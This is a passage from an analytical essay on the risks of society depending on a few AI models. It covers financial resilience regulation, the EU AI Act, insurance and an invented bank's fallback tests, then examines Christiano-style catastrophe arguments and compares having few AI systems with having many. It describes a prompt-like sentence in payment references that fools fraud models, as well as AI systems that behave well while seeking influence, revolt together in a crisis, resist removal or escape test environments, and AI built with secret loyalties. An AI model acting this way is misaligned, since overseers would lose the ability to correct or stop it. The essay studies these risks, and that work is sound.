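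Before a bank signs a contract for an important function, it has to check whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies heavily on that provider or its close partners. If so, it has to weigh the alternatives. But there is no cap on this reliance like the 25% limit on a bank's lending to one borrower. A cap would need a common unit, and there is no accepted way to add up a bank's dependence on one model for fraud checks, loan decisions and customer service.

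The bank also needs an exit plan for each technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its work and data without disrupting customers. The bank has to test and review it periodically. The plan must account for a decline in the quality of a service as well as its complete failure. In principle this includes a model that gets worse without obvious signs, but the bank has to notice the decline before it can use the plan.

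Each firm also keeps a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors. This may be the most valuable part of the law for concentration risk, because supervisors can combine the registers and find a dependence that no single bank can see. But gaps in the entries can hide that dependence. If a software company buys access to a base model through a cloud company, the bank may record both companies and never learn which model the software uses.

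European supervisors use this information to choose which providers to oversee directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these providers and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of a provider. This is safe only if the banks' exit plans work.

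### Britain's critical third parties

British rules have two parts, the first of which applies to financial firms themselves. Each firm must identify its important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each one, map what each relies on, and show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible crisis. The limit is usually a length of time, which suits an outage much better than a run of wrong answers.

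The second part deals with suppliers whose failure could harm many firms at once. The Treasury can name such a supplier as a critical third party, which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee together. In July 2026 the Treasury named the first four, which were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

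None of the nine mainly develops AI models, so OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. All four cloud businesses sell access to AI models, and Google also develops leading ones. But oversight covers only specific services that are important to the whole system, so naming a cloud company doesn't automatically bring every model it offers under supervision.

The Treasury could add an AI developer to the list of critical suppliers later, since the law sets no maximum number, though the government expects the list to stay short. The rules would be useful for a model provider, because critical suppliers must map what their services depend on, manage risks in their supply chains, control changes and prepare for the end of a service. To prepare properly, a developer would have to know which customers would be in trouble if it withdrew a model.

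Resilience rules help firms withstand a failure, but they were designed for suppliers that stop working, and they give supervisors no way to judge whether a model has the right aims. This gap matters because AI is tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns. The report also cites recent incidents with AI agents as evidence that the systems are hard to align and control.

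British law has little else that would do this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what the committee considers missing, including powers to get access to models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a large effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of the harm they could do to health, safety, security, rights or society. The harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a base model to the products built on it.

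The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also put a model in the class for other reasons, including its number of users. The law presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. This threshold also measures the number of users, not what they would lose.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever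 is higher.

These powers target faults in the model, which the financial rules mostly don't cover. A good evaluation might catch a model's tendency to flatter users or break out of a sandbox before thousands of companies adopt the model. However, the power to withdraw a model becomes less useful the more its customers depend on it. If hospitals and banks had no substitute, the Commission would have to choose, as described earlier, between leaving a faulty system in use and causing a large loss by stopping it.

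Shelby argues that the two kinds of law are not coordinated. Rules such as the AI Act cover whether a system is fit to rely on, while resilience rules cover whether a service survives when the system fails. A loan model could be accurate, fair and well documented, and a bank's lending department could still have to close if the model failed. Inside a firm, different teams often handle the two subjects and rarely share a list of systems.

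Banks already have to follow the resilience rules, but under an agreement reached in May 2026, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, don't start until December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they start in August 2028.

The following table compares what the rules would do about four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Financial resilience rules (EU and UK) | Direct oversight of critical suppliers (EU and UK) | EU AI Act |
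|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud stops | Firms must have a tested plan | Covers the largest cloud companies | Little effect |
| A developer withdraws its model | Firms must plan for it if the service is important | No leading stand-alone AI developer on the lists described | Little effect |
| A model quietly gives wrong answers | Covered in principle, but only once somebody notices | Limited | Testing may find it, and serious cases must be reported |
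| Rival models share a flaw | No specific protection | No specific protection | Might be found one model at a time |

The last row is the weakest because each of these rules focuses on an individual contract, company or model, and a flaw that rival models share isn't confined to any one of them.

### What insurers will pay for

An insurer doesn't need to know whose fault a loss was before it pays the customer, so insurance could help fill the gap. But insurers are wary of any cause that could produce thousands of claims at once, a risk they call accumulation.

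Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million through an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay €100 million a year. If the failures are independent, about 80 to 120 firms will claim in most years, and a premium of €12,000 per firm, or €120 million in total, will usually be enough. If all 10,000 firms use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €10 billion in the other. That is more than 83 years of premiums, and the failure could happen before the insurer has collected them.

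An insurer can pass part of such a loss to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. But if the model is widely used around the world, the reinsurer will get claims from many insurers for the same event. Spreading risk geographically therefore works much less well for software used in both Texas and Bavaria than for floods, which rarely hit both places at once.

Some insurers therefore sell cyber policies that pay less when one event hits many customers. If the limit for such events is €50,000 per firm, the insurer in the example pays €500 million instead of €10 billion, and each firm recovers only 5% of its loss. A firm that suffered the same loss alone would recover the full €1 million. These policies therefore give firms the least protection against the simultaneous losses that make a shared system dangerous.

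Waiting periods have a similar effect, because policies that cover lost business often start to pay only after 8 to 12 hours. With a 12-hour wait, a customer could have claimed for less than three and a half hours of OpenAI's long outage in June 2025, and for none of the shorter provider outages described earlier. Many policies also exclude losses caused by government orders, so they might not have covered the loss of access in June 2026.

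Some exclusions are broader. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most catastrophic government-backed attacks. In the United States, standard wording available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions protect insurers from bankruptcy, but they leave the loss with customers or shift it to the government.

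Insurers could still reduce the risk by charging less to firms that have tried out a substitute, much as they do for buildings with sprinklers. To do this well, they need to know which base models their customers use, and many customers don't know themselves. A payout is also a poor replacement for some services, because a hospital can't treat a patient tonight with money that arrives next month.

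### Checking one bank

The rules leave firms to work out how much they depend on AI systems. Shelby proposes that firms map these systems, rank them by how important and how replaceable they are, and be required to have a fallback. The following example of an invented bank shows how such a check could work.

The bank has 12 AI systems from nine suppliers, none of which provides more than two (17%). When the bank asks each supplier which base model it uses, it learns that seven systems run on model A and three on model B. The suppliers of the other two won't say. At least 58% of the systems therefore depend on model A, a concentration that the bank's list of contracts doesn't show. The bank also finds that one cloud hosts both models, so it arranges to use model B through a different cloud.

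The bank then looks at its most urgent system, in which an AI agent running on model A releases or holds payments that ordinary software has marked as suspicious. The software marks 6,000 payments a day, or 250 an hour, and the bank has decided that no customer should wait more than four hours for an answer.

The bank times a switch to model B. The first attempt takes nine hours because model B lays out its answers differently and holds three times as many payments as model A. Engineers rewrite the instructions and keep them ready. On the second attempt, they notice the failure in five minutes, redirect the payments in 25, and spend three hours checking the results. This takes three and a half hours in total, just within the limit. The bank should repeat the exercise when either model changes, since an update could make the prepared instructions useless.

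Finally, the bank runs a day without AI. It has 40 people who can still review payments, and each gets through ten an hour for seven hours. Together they review 2,800, fewer than half of the day's payments. The bank would need 86 people to review them all.

The bank could train more staff, but for a short failure it would be cheaper to have the reviewers check the largest payments and release the other 3,200 unchecked. If those average €60 and 5% are fraudulent, the bank loses about €9,600 that day. It can tolerate that loss if the failure ends before fraudsters learn that small payments are going through unchecked.

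A trial like this can also test whether people are still good at the job. The bank can mix 100 old cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and count how many they get right. If they do badly, the 2,800 reviews are less reliable than they seem.

### What the bank's check misses

Everything went fairly well partly because the bank announced each failure in advance. Staff would get no such warning if a model quietly got worse. Suppose 0.5% of the payments that model A releases are normally fraudulent, an update raises this to 2%, and the bank can tolerate the higher rate for three days. If staff recheck 50 released payments a day, they will find about one bad one a day, compared with one every four days before, and may need ten days to be confident that the rate has changed. If they recheck 500 a day, they will find about ten on the first day, compared with two or three before. The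 bank then has time to switch, but the rechecking takes seven people a full working day.

The bank also tested the switch on an ordinary day, when no other banks were competing for model B's capacity. If model B's provider could accept only 40% of this bank's requests in a real failure, another 150 payments would join the queue every hour, and the people and simple rules from the day without AI would have to handle them. Each bank could pass its own check while relying on the same spare capacity as the others, and only a supervisor who compared their plans would notice.

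The check also does not cover the bank's customers. If many of the businesses it has lent to depend on model A, their failure to repay could hurt the bank more than the loss of its own systems. The ECB study describes this indirect exposure, which does not appear in a list of the bank's technology contracts.

The most serious omission is a flaw that both models share. Suppose fraudsters discover that a certain sentence in the payment reference makes model A treat a payment as already approved. They send 200 such payments a day, and model A releases them all. The bank discovers the fraud and switches to model B in three and a half hours, as planned. But the same sentence works on model B 60% of the time, so it still releases 120 of the 200 payments each day.

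The timed switch did not reveal this. The bank ran it on ordinary payments, and the two models made the same decision on 98% of them. Its engineers took that agreement as evidence that the substitute worked, which it is when model A is right. But models from different providers often make the same mistakes, so some of the agreement may have come from shared errors.

The bank can improve the check by testing model B on cases model A is known to have got wrong. If model B repeats 60 of 100 mistakes, switching would remove only about 40% of the losses from mistakes of that kind. The bank could then look for a third model that repeats fewer of them, or add a simple rule that ignores the payment reference.

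This works only for mistakes that somebody has already found. The bank's 40 reviewers may be a better backup than model B against new ones, because a sentence that fools a language model won't necessarily fool a person. But they can review only 2,800 payments a day.

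## The argument that such dependence could end in catastrophe

The invented bank could lose both its models and still have people review 2,800 payments a day. Some researchers worry about a future in which few such people are left, and in which power companies, hospitals and food distributors lose the use of their AI systems in the same week. The argument that dependence on AI could end in catastrophe has four premises:

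1. Functions that society can't do without will depend on a few AI systems.
2. Those systems will have serious flaws that nobody has found.
3. The flaws will show in many places at once.
4. People will be unable to recover in time.

"In time" is ambiguous. If food and medicine run out before services return, millions of people could die, but the survivors might still rebuild. An existential catastrophe is worse because the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes three outcomes in this category: human extinction, a collapse that rules out any worthwhile future for civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over civilisation's direction. The four premises are enough to argue for a disaster that kills millions, but an argument for existential catastrophe must also explain why humanity would never recover.

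### Christiano's scenario

The main source for the argument is *What failure looks like*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It describes two ways in which things could go wrong after people have handed much of the world's work to AI. Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would begin with one malicious AI system taking its makers by surprise.

One route is gradual. AI is especially good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, so a police force might use it to reduce reported crime, which isn't the same as reducing crime. For a while people notice the difference and correct the measures, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct, and they lose control of it without any single moment of crisis. This route doesn't depend on premise 3.

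The other scenario is sudden, and Christiano calls it a "correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. Their failures put other systems in situations unlike those they were trained on, so those systems fail too. Frightened people make mistakes as well. Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand this without AI's help, unless society had already made a large and expensive effort to reduce its dependence.

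Christiano wasn't predicting either outcome. He wrote in the comments below the post that people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The sudden failure can happen in two ways, and different evidence is needed to support each. In the accidental version, the systems fail together. In the strategic version, some of them have been pursuing influence all along and have behaved well because that was the best way to gain it. They stop cooperating once a crisis makes that the better way to gain influence.

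| | Accidental version | Strategic version |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden flaw | Mistakes in unfamiliar conditions | An aim of gaining or keeping influence |
| Why it shows everywhere | A shock changes what many systems face, or failures spread | A crisis makes it pay for many systems to stop cooperating |
| What prevents recovery | Lost skills, scarce repair staff, failed communications | The same, plus systems that resist |
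| Main evidence | Real outages and measured shared errors | Mostly theory, with some worrying behaviour in tests |

### Dependence on a few systems

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagined a society in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. A society could become this dependent through many decisions that each save money, like the haulage company's decision to let its planners go.

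*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that reliance on a few models and platforms exposes otherwise unconnected sectors to correlated failures. This explains how the danger could arise but doesn't measure it. The figures on present dependence mostly show that people use AI, not that they couldn't manage without it.

Dependence on a technology also isn't new. A member of Christiano's audience said a power grid failure might already kill a large part of humanity, and Christiano agreed this was plausible. Societies accept that risk and maintain their grids.

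Engineers understand how a power grid works, however, and know what to rebuild after a failure. Christiano expects that with enough automation, there will be important fields that no person understands well, and AI systems will do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. People would then need the same kind of system that had failed to fix the failure.

The word "few" is the more doubtful part of the premise, since essential work might be spread across dozens of providers. But different providers' models often make the same mistakes, so a society with many providers could still face much the same danger.

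### Flaws that nobody has found

Developers have good reasons not to release an obviously dangerous system. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that the systems to worry about are the ones that do well in tests, because their usefulness makes them hard to resist. Good test results, like those of the poisoned models, don't show how a system will behave in every situation it later meets, especially if the world is changing fast and the system gains new abilities after release.

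Widely used systems will therefore probably have some serious flaws. But a flaw big enough to cause a catastrophe might not stay hidden, because smaller failures might reveal it first. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice such a problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots. The escapes from test environments in 2026 fit this description and had some of the effect Garfinkel hoped for. The companies paused some training, and newer models misbehaved less in tests.

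Carlsmith nonetheless thinks relying on warning shots is too optimistic. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a repair may only hide it. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. More capable systems can also better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. And some developers may understand the danger and release the system anyway, so the argument also holds if the flaw is known but unfixed.

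Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may see no medium-sized ones to warn them before a large one. If people train a system by punishing all the misbehaviour they manage to correct, it might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. Christiano didn't know which was more likely.

These replies mostly concern the strategic version. Ordinary mistakes aren't deliberately concealed from testers, so warning shots should be more useful against accidents. But some accidental flaws can stay hidden because the conditions that reveal them are rare. For example, a model might control electricity distribution well unless half a country's power stations are offline. Engineers can simulate that emergency, but the simulation may leave out whatever would make the model fail in a real one.

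### Failing everywhere at once

Many systems can share a flaw without failing at the same time. Suppose 10,000 firms use a model that misreads a rare customs form, and each firm receives such a form once every two years on average. About 14 firms a day will run into the problem, so fewer than 200 will have been affected after two weeks. By then, reports from those firms may have alerted the others and led the provider to correct the model.

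The firms will fail together only if they all face the same difficulty at the same time. A bad update, a coordinated attack or a crisis can cause this. If a war closes the ports and stops international payments overnight, all 10,000 firms will need their models to handle conditions the next morning that none of them has seen before.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-cause failures from cascades, which Christiano's scenario combines. A cascade can happen even if the services have no weakness in common. For example, a power cut stops the telephones, and then lorry drivers don't know where to go. They cite mathematical models in which networks that depend on one another can be more vulnerable together than each would be alone. They add that these models don't show how real infrastructure would behave, and that correlated failures don't prove that a cascade is under way.

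Good evidence supports only part of this premise. Different models share errors and weaknesses, so we can be fairly confident that simultaneous failures will happen. It is much harder to say how many essential services one of these failures could disable. The studies described earlier didn't test systems running hospitals and ports during an emergency. Real systems also have different instructions, permissions and human checks, which could prevent the same wrong answer from doing the same damage everywhere.

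### Recovering too late

Repair can become harder as a failure spreads. When communications fail, emergency crews are harder to organise, which delays the repair of communications. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society may still have equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together. Its backups may also depend on the same networks, institutions or models as the systems they are meant to replace.

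People might also be unwilling to switch off faulty systems because of what they would lose, as in the extended off-switch game. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined a society that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could collectively prevent anyone from removing them. The lack of an alternative would be a problem in both versions of the argument, but only the strategic version involves active resistance.

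The main difficulty with premise 4 is that a terrible disaster need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even widespread failure of critical infrastructure wouldn't by itself amount to an existential outcome. They also say that concentration doesn't establish catastrophe on its own, though they mean the concentration of power in a few hands. Anyone who claims that a failure would be permanent has to explain why no realistic path to recovery would remain. People live in many places and circumstances, some could adapt, and past disasters have killed enormous numbers without ending civilisation. A society that hasn't recovered after ten years may still recover later.

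Carlsmith also sees a very large gap between misbehaviour that causes more than $1 trillion of damage and nearly all of humanity losing power. Frightening failures can provoke strong reactions, as when nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised Christiano's scenario as vague on this point. Revisiting the post about a year after it appeared, Ngo commented that it didn't distinguish between shocks society could recover from and those it couldn't. He added that it didn't specify whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. He now thought the scenario less likely than he had before.

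One reply is that past disasters may be a poor guide, because the survivors usually included people who knew how to farm, build and treat the sick. If AI systems had done most of that work for a generation, fewer survivors would know how to do it, and the instructions might be stored on machines that no longer worked.

This reply supports the fear of mass deaths much better than the fear of permanent loss. If the failure is accidental, nothing works against the repair. Engineers with a copy of an older model and some working computers could restart it for the most urgent tasks. Elsewhere, people could relearn the work, though slowly, badly and with terrible loss of life. A permanent loss seems to need something more, such as a war that the failure sets off or AI systems that work against recovery.

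### Would AI systems seek influence?

In the strategic version of the argument, the AI system itself is the opponent. Christiano argues that training tries out many ways of behaving and strengthens those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because it has to please its developers to be put into use. Developers therefore can't use the scores to distinguish it from a system that has the intended aim.

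Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He saw a reason for hope because training changes a model gradually, so a model might learn roughly the right aims before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

Fears of AI catastrophe often rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, including power, because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong form of this thesis, and that the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish this strong form.

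This is a serious objection to the strategic version, but it doesn't apply to the accidental version. Christiano's argument partly avoids it. In the comments on the post, Christiano worried more that training would happen to select systems that seek influence than that a system would work out that influence serves its goal. But there is little evidence that training would select such systems. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can act together against their operators' wishes, but those agents were mainly after test answers, not influence.

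### Would the systems police one another?

Soon after Christiano published the post, Ngo objected that even if many AI systems wanted influence, they might restrain one another. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should want to prevent one. Ngo compared them to world leaders. If every leader staged a coup on the same day, the world might be unable to recover, but this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and hold one another to the plan.

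An example with invented numbers helps clarify the disagreement, including Ngo's point that more influential systems have more to lose. Suppose a system has influence worth 10 to it if it keeps cooperating. If it joins a revolt against human control, it ends up with 30 if the revolt succeeds and nothing if it fails. It gains by joining only if the chance of success is above 33%. A system that already has influence worth 25, facing the same outcomes, needs a chance above 83%.

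Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a system might expect people to eventually organise and take back its influence. If the system with 10 expects to end up with only 2, it gains by joining whenever the chance of success is above about 7%. A catastrophe could also increase the reward, because the system might seize resources in the confusion, or people might give it more power to deal with the emergency.

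Dai's example was China's Warlord Era. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the central government lost control of the army, and commanders across the country became rulers of their own territories. Dai thought they had done this without especially strong agreements among themselves. On this view, today's leaders refrain from coups because most of them couldn't achieve more with a coup than with the power they already have, not because coordinating would be hard.

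The example shows that many people can turn against a weakened centre at about the same time, each for their own reasons. It is weaker evidence for a permanent catastrophe. The commanders already had armies, they fought one another, and by 1928 China was under one government again, at least in name. Rival AI systems might also fight among themselves, which could give people a chance to regain control or could make the destruction worse.

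Ngo answered that coordination was still the central question, and that it seemed difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Ngo accepted that systems might well reach that point if nobody solved alignment, but was unsure things would go wrong in this particular way.

Christiano's 2023 talk offers a way to reconcile the two positions. While most AI systems cooperate, they all behave well because each expects the others to stop it if it rebels. If most rebel, nobody is left to stop them. Both situations are stable, but a shock such as a war could move the world from the first to the second by making it harder for people to notice and respond. In the example, systems with influence worth 10 stay loyal while they estimate a rebellion's chance of success at 20%. If a war raises that chance to 40%, they all gain by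 joining, and each one that joins improves the chance for the rest.

Policing can therefore work for years and then fail in a crisis, when people need it most. How well it works also depends on which systems do the policing. A system with the aims its developers intended would report a revolt however likely the revolt was to succeed. Christiano worries that the most capable systems might all have the same problem because developers trained them in the same way.

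### Putting numbers on the argument

The chance that an argument with four premises holds is the chance that all four are true. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a premise is true if the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 80% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0.56% |
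| Premises 1 and 2 certain | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Premises 3 and 4 three times as likely | 80% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Premise 4 five times as likely | 80% | 70% | 10% | 50% | 2.8% |

Making the first two premises certain would less than double the overall probability, because they were already likely, while tripling the probability of each of the last two would multiply it by nine. People who accept that society will depend on flawed AI systems can therefore still disagree enormously about the danger, and most of their disagreement will be about premises 3 and 4.

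Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier premises as given, which people often forget. Premise 4, for example, concerns a failure that has already hit essential services everywhere, so the neighbours who would normally help are in trouble too. The probability that society could not recover might then be 50%, as in the last row. Someone who thought of typical AI failures instead might say 10%, which would make the result a fifth as high.

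The premises can also be linked by a common cause. Suppose governments and developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 10% chance of being true. If they are careless, each has a 70% chance. The chance that all three are true is then 0.1% in the careful case and 34.3% in the careless one, which averages to 17.2%. Averaging the figures for each premise first, to get 40%, and then multiplying the three averages gives only 6.4%, because this method ignores the common cause.

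Links between premises can also lower the risk. A country that knows its hospitals depend on one model may test it more thoroughly and keep more staff trained, so premise 1 could make premises 2 and 4 less likely. Treating the premises as independent can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it.

Carlsmith did a similar calculation for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. That scenario resembles the strategic version but doesn't focus on shared dependence. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, and got about 5%. Carlsmith warned that people may treat such premises as less closely linked than they are, and that adding more premises tends to lower the result. Using low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to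 more than 10%. Such a wide range from one careful person using one argument is a reason to use these calculations to find out which premises matter, and not to put much trust in the total.

Premise 4 also has to be split by whether the catastrophe is permanent. Suppose the accidental version has a 2.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one in 100 such catastrophes is permanent. Its chance of causing a permanent catastrophe is then 0.028%. Suppose the strategic version has only a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, but half of those are permanent. Its chance of causing a permanent catastrophe is then 0.1%. With these numbers, the strategic version is more than three times as likely as the accidental version to cause a permanent catastrophe, even though it is only one-fourteenth as likely to cause a catastrophe of any kind.

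Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a complete estimate must also include permanent losses that don't begin with a catastrophe, such as Christiano's gradual route. A low figure for the four-premise argument therefore doesn't show that the total risk is low. They give no probabilities of their own, because nobody has the measurements needed to justify any.

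## Whether few systems or many would be safer

Spreading work over many AI systems instead of a few flawed ones might reduce the damage from a failure that affects everyone using the same system. But it would also give more people powerful systems, and some of those people would be careless or hostile. Which arrangement is safer depends heavily on how well people can control the systems.

### Four cases

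Control works, in the sense used here, if a system does what its controllers want and they can correct or stop it. This can be true even when the controllers want something terrible.

| | Control fails | Control works |
|---|---|---|
| Few strong systems | One very large accident | Great power for whoever controls them |
| Many strong systems | More chances of an accident, though less of society depends on each system | Defence and misuse both spread widely |

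The catastrophe argument is mostly about the case where there are few systems and developers fail to control them. If there were many such systems, there would be more accidents in total. If each of ten independent systems has a 2% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 18%. Having ten systems is then much worse than having one if a single escaped system can do all the damage, as with the leaked secret in the earlier example. But the other nine developers and their systems might contain the one that escaped. They would have to succeed about 90% of the time to bring the risk back down to 2%, and they may fail if their systems share the flaw that let it escape.

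If people can control advanced AI systems and many have powerful ones, safety depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose 10,000 organisations get a system that finds weaknesses in software, and ten of them are criminal. The other 9,990 can use it to repair their own programs, so most people may end up safer. If the system helps its users design a dangerous biological virus, the ten criminal organisations may be enough to cause a disaster, because the rest can't vaccinate everyone in time.

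With few systems and working control, accidents are rare. The danger then comes from the people who give the orders.

### Power for whoever holds the controls

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes this danger in detail. Large undertakings have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A plan fails if enough of the people it depends on refuse to take part. A small group with a large AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade so many people.

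Such a group might train military systems to obey one official instead of the law, or give them a secret loyalty that ordinary use doesn't reveal. It might also outgrow the rest of the world economically. Suppose a company with 1% of the world's output grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 5%. It would produce as much as the rest of the world in about 13 years and 99% of all output in about 26. If most people also got their advice from the company's AI, slightly biased answers could keep them from noticing what was happening or organising against the company.

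The result could be hard to reverse. Strikes give people no leverage when machines do the work, and AI systems could carry out a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do.

A permanent loss could happen this way without any accident, but the case for it is largely theoretical. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes quite speculative and notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Competition might keep strong AI widely available, and the people who hold power today would fight to stay in power.

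Better control can still make this danger worse. The robot in the off-switch game serves one human. If an action is worth +10 to that human and −20 to everyone else, a selfish human will allow it, even if the off switch works as intended.

Unreliable AI may deter a coup, because the plotters fear it will turn on them. Suppose a group would gain 30 from seizing power with an obedient AI and lose 100 if the AI turned on it. The coup is worth trying only if the AI is more than about 77% likely to obey. A developer that raises the likelihood of obedience from 70% to 90% makes accidents less likely, but also makes the coup worth trying.

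The following model, again with invented numbers, combines accidents and abuse. If control fails, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with few systems and 20% with many, because more systems can go wrong. If control works, the chance of a permanent seizure of power with few systems is 6%, while the chance of a disaster through misuse with many systems is only 2%, because other people's systems can resist.

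| Chance that control works | Few systems: accident + abuse | Many systems: accident + abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% + 3% = 8% | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| 70% | 3% + 4.2% = 7.2% | 6% + 1.4% = 7.4% |
| 90% | 1% + 5.4% = 6.4% | 2% + 1.8% = 3.8% |

In this model, having a few systems is safer than having many if control is less than about 71% likely to work, and having many is safer if the likelihood is higher. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore want opposite policies if they disagree about how likely developers are to solve the control problem.

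With few systems, raising the chance that control works from 50% to 90% lowers the risk of an accident by four percentage points and raises the risk of abuse by 2.4. If working control led to a seizure of power 12% of the time instead of 6%, the same improvement would raise the total risk from 11% to 11.8%. This is no reason to leave AI unreliable, since people can also reduce abuse by limiting what the controllers may do. The crossover at 71% depends on the assumption that having many systems leads to more catastrophic accidents. If the systems were good at containing one another's accidents, having many could be safer whatever the chance that control works.

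### The case for few

The most thorough comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought. It is about whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.

A single project would be easier to inspect. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six outside assessors broad access to its work, and the same coverage at 50 developers would take 300 people with the same rare skills. But merging developers into one project would also remove the rivals whose experts could recognise malpractice and would have a reason to expose it, and fewer people would be qualified to act as inspectors.

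A merged project could also spend more on safety than any of the separate ones, and correct a fault for all its users at once. Forethought discusses this advantage mainly in relation to the theft of model weights. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and would probably get the government's best protection.

However, a project that held all the West's best AI would be a more attractive target, and thieves might strike before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the projects it replaced. The government could instead protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought thinks a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also more tempting to steal. It would therefore do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China.

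Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety that a sole developer wouldn't have. 80,000 Hours accepts that removing this pressure is one of the main benefits of concentration. But competition can improve safety, because companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Governments can also regulate the race between companies, and teams inside a single project may still race one another.

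A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and pooling their chips would put them 12 months ahead. They could then spend six months on safety and still keep a six-month lead. But if China pooled its own chips and gained six months too, the lead would be back to six months, and both countries would reach dangerous AI sooner. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And if its founders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

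Keeping strong AI in few hands also slows the spread of dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons. 80,000 Hours agrees that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had such abilities, and that one country holding all the power would remove the risk of war between great powers. But the struggle to become that country could make war more likely. 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce these risks without giving one group so much power.

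It may also be hard to keep advanced AI in the hands of a few. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a newly released closed model has a dangerous ability, people may be able to download a model with similar abilities within half a year. Four months is long enough to patch some software but too short to prepare a country's hospitals for a new disease.

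### The case for many

Having several providers removes a single point of failure, but it protects much less against mistakes that their models share. Similarity between models matters less for power concentration. If ten companies sell nearly identical models, all ten may misread the same invoice, but a chief executive can order only their own company's model to favour that company. This protection fails if the models learn to favour one company from a source they share, such as training text that the company's model wrote.

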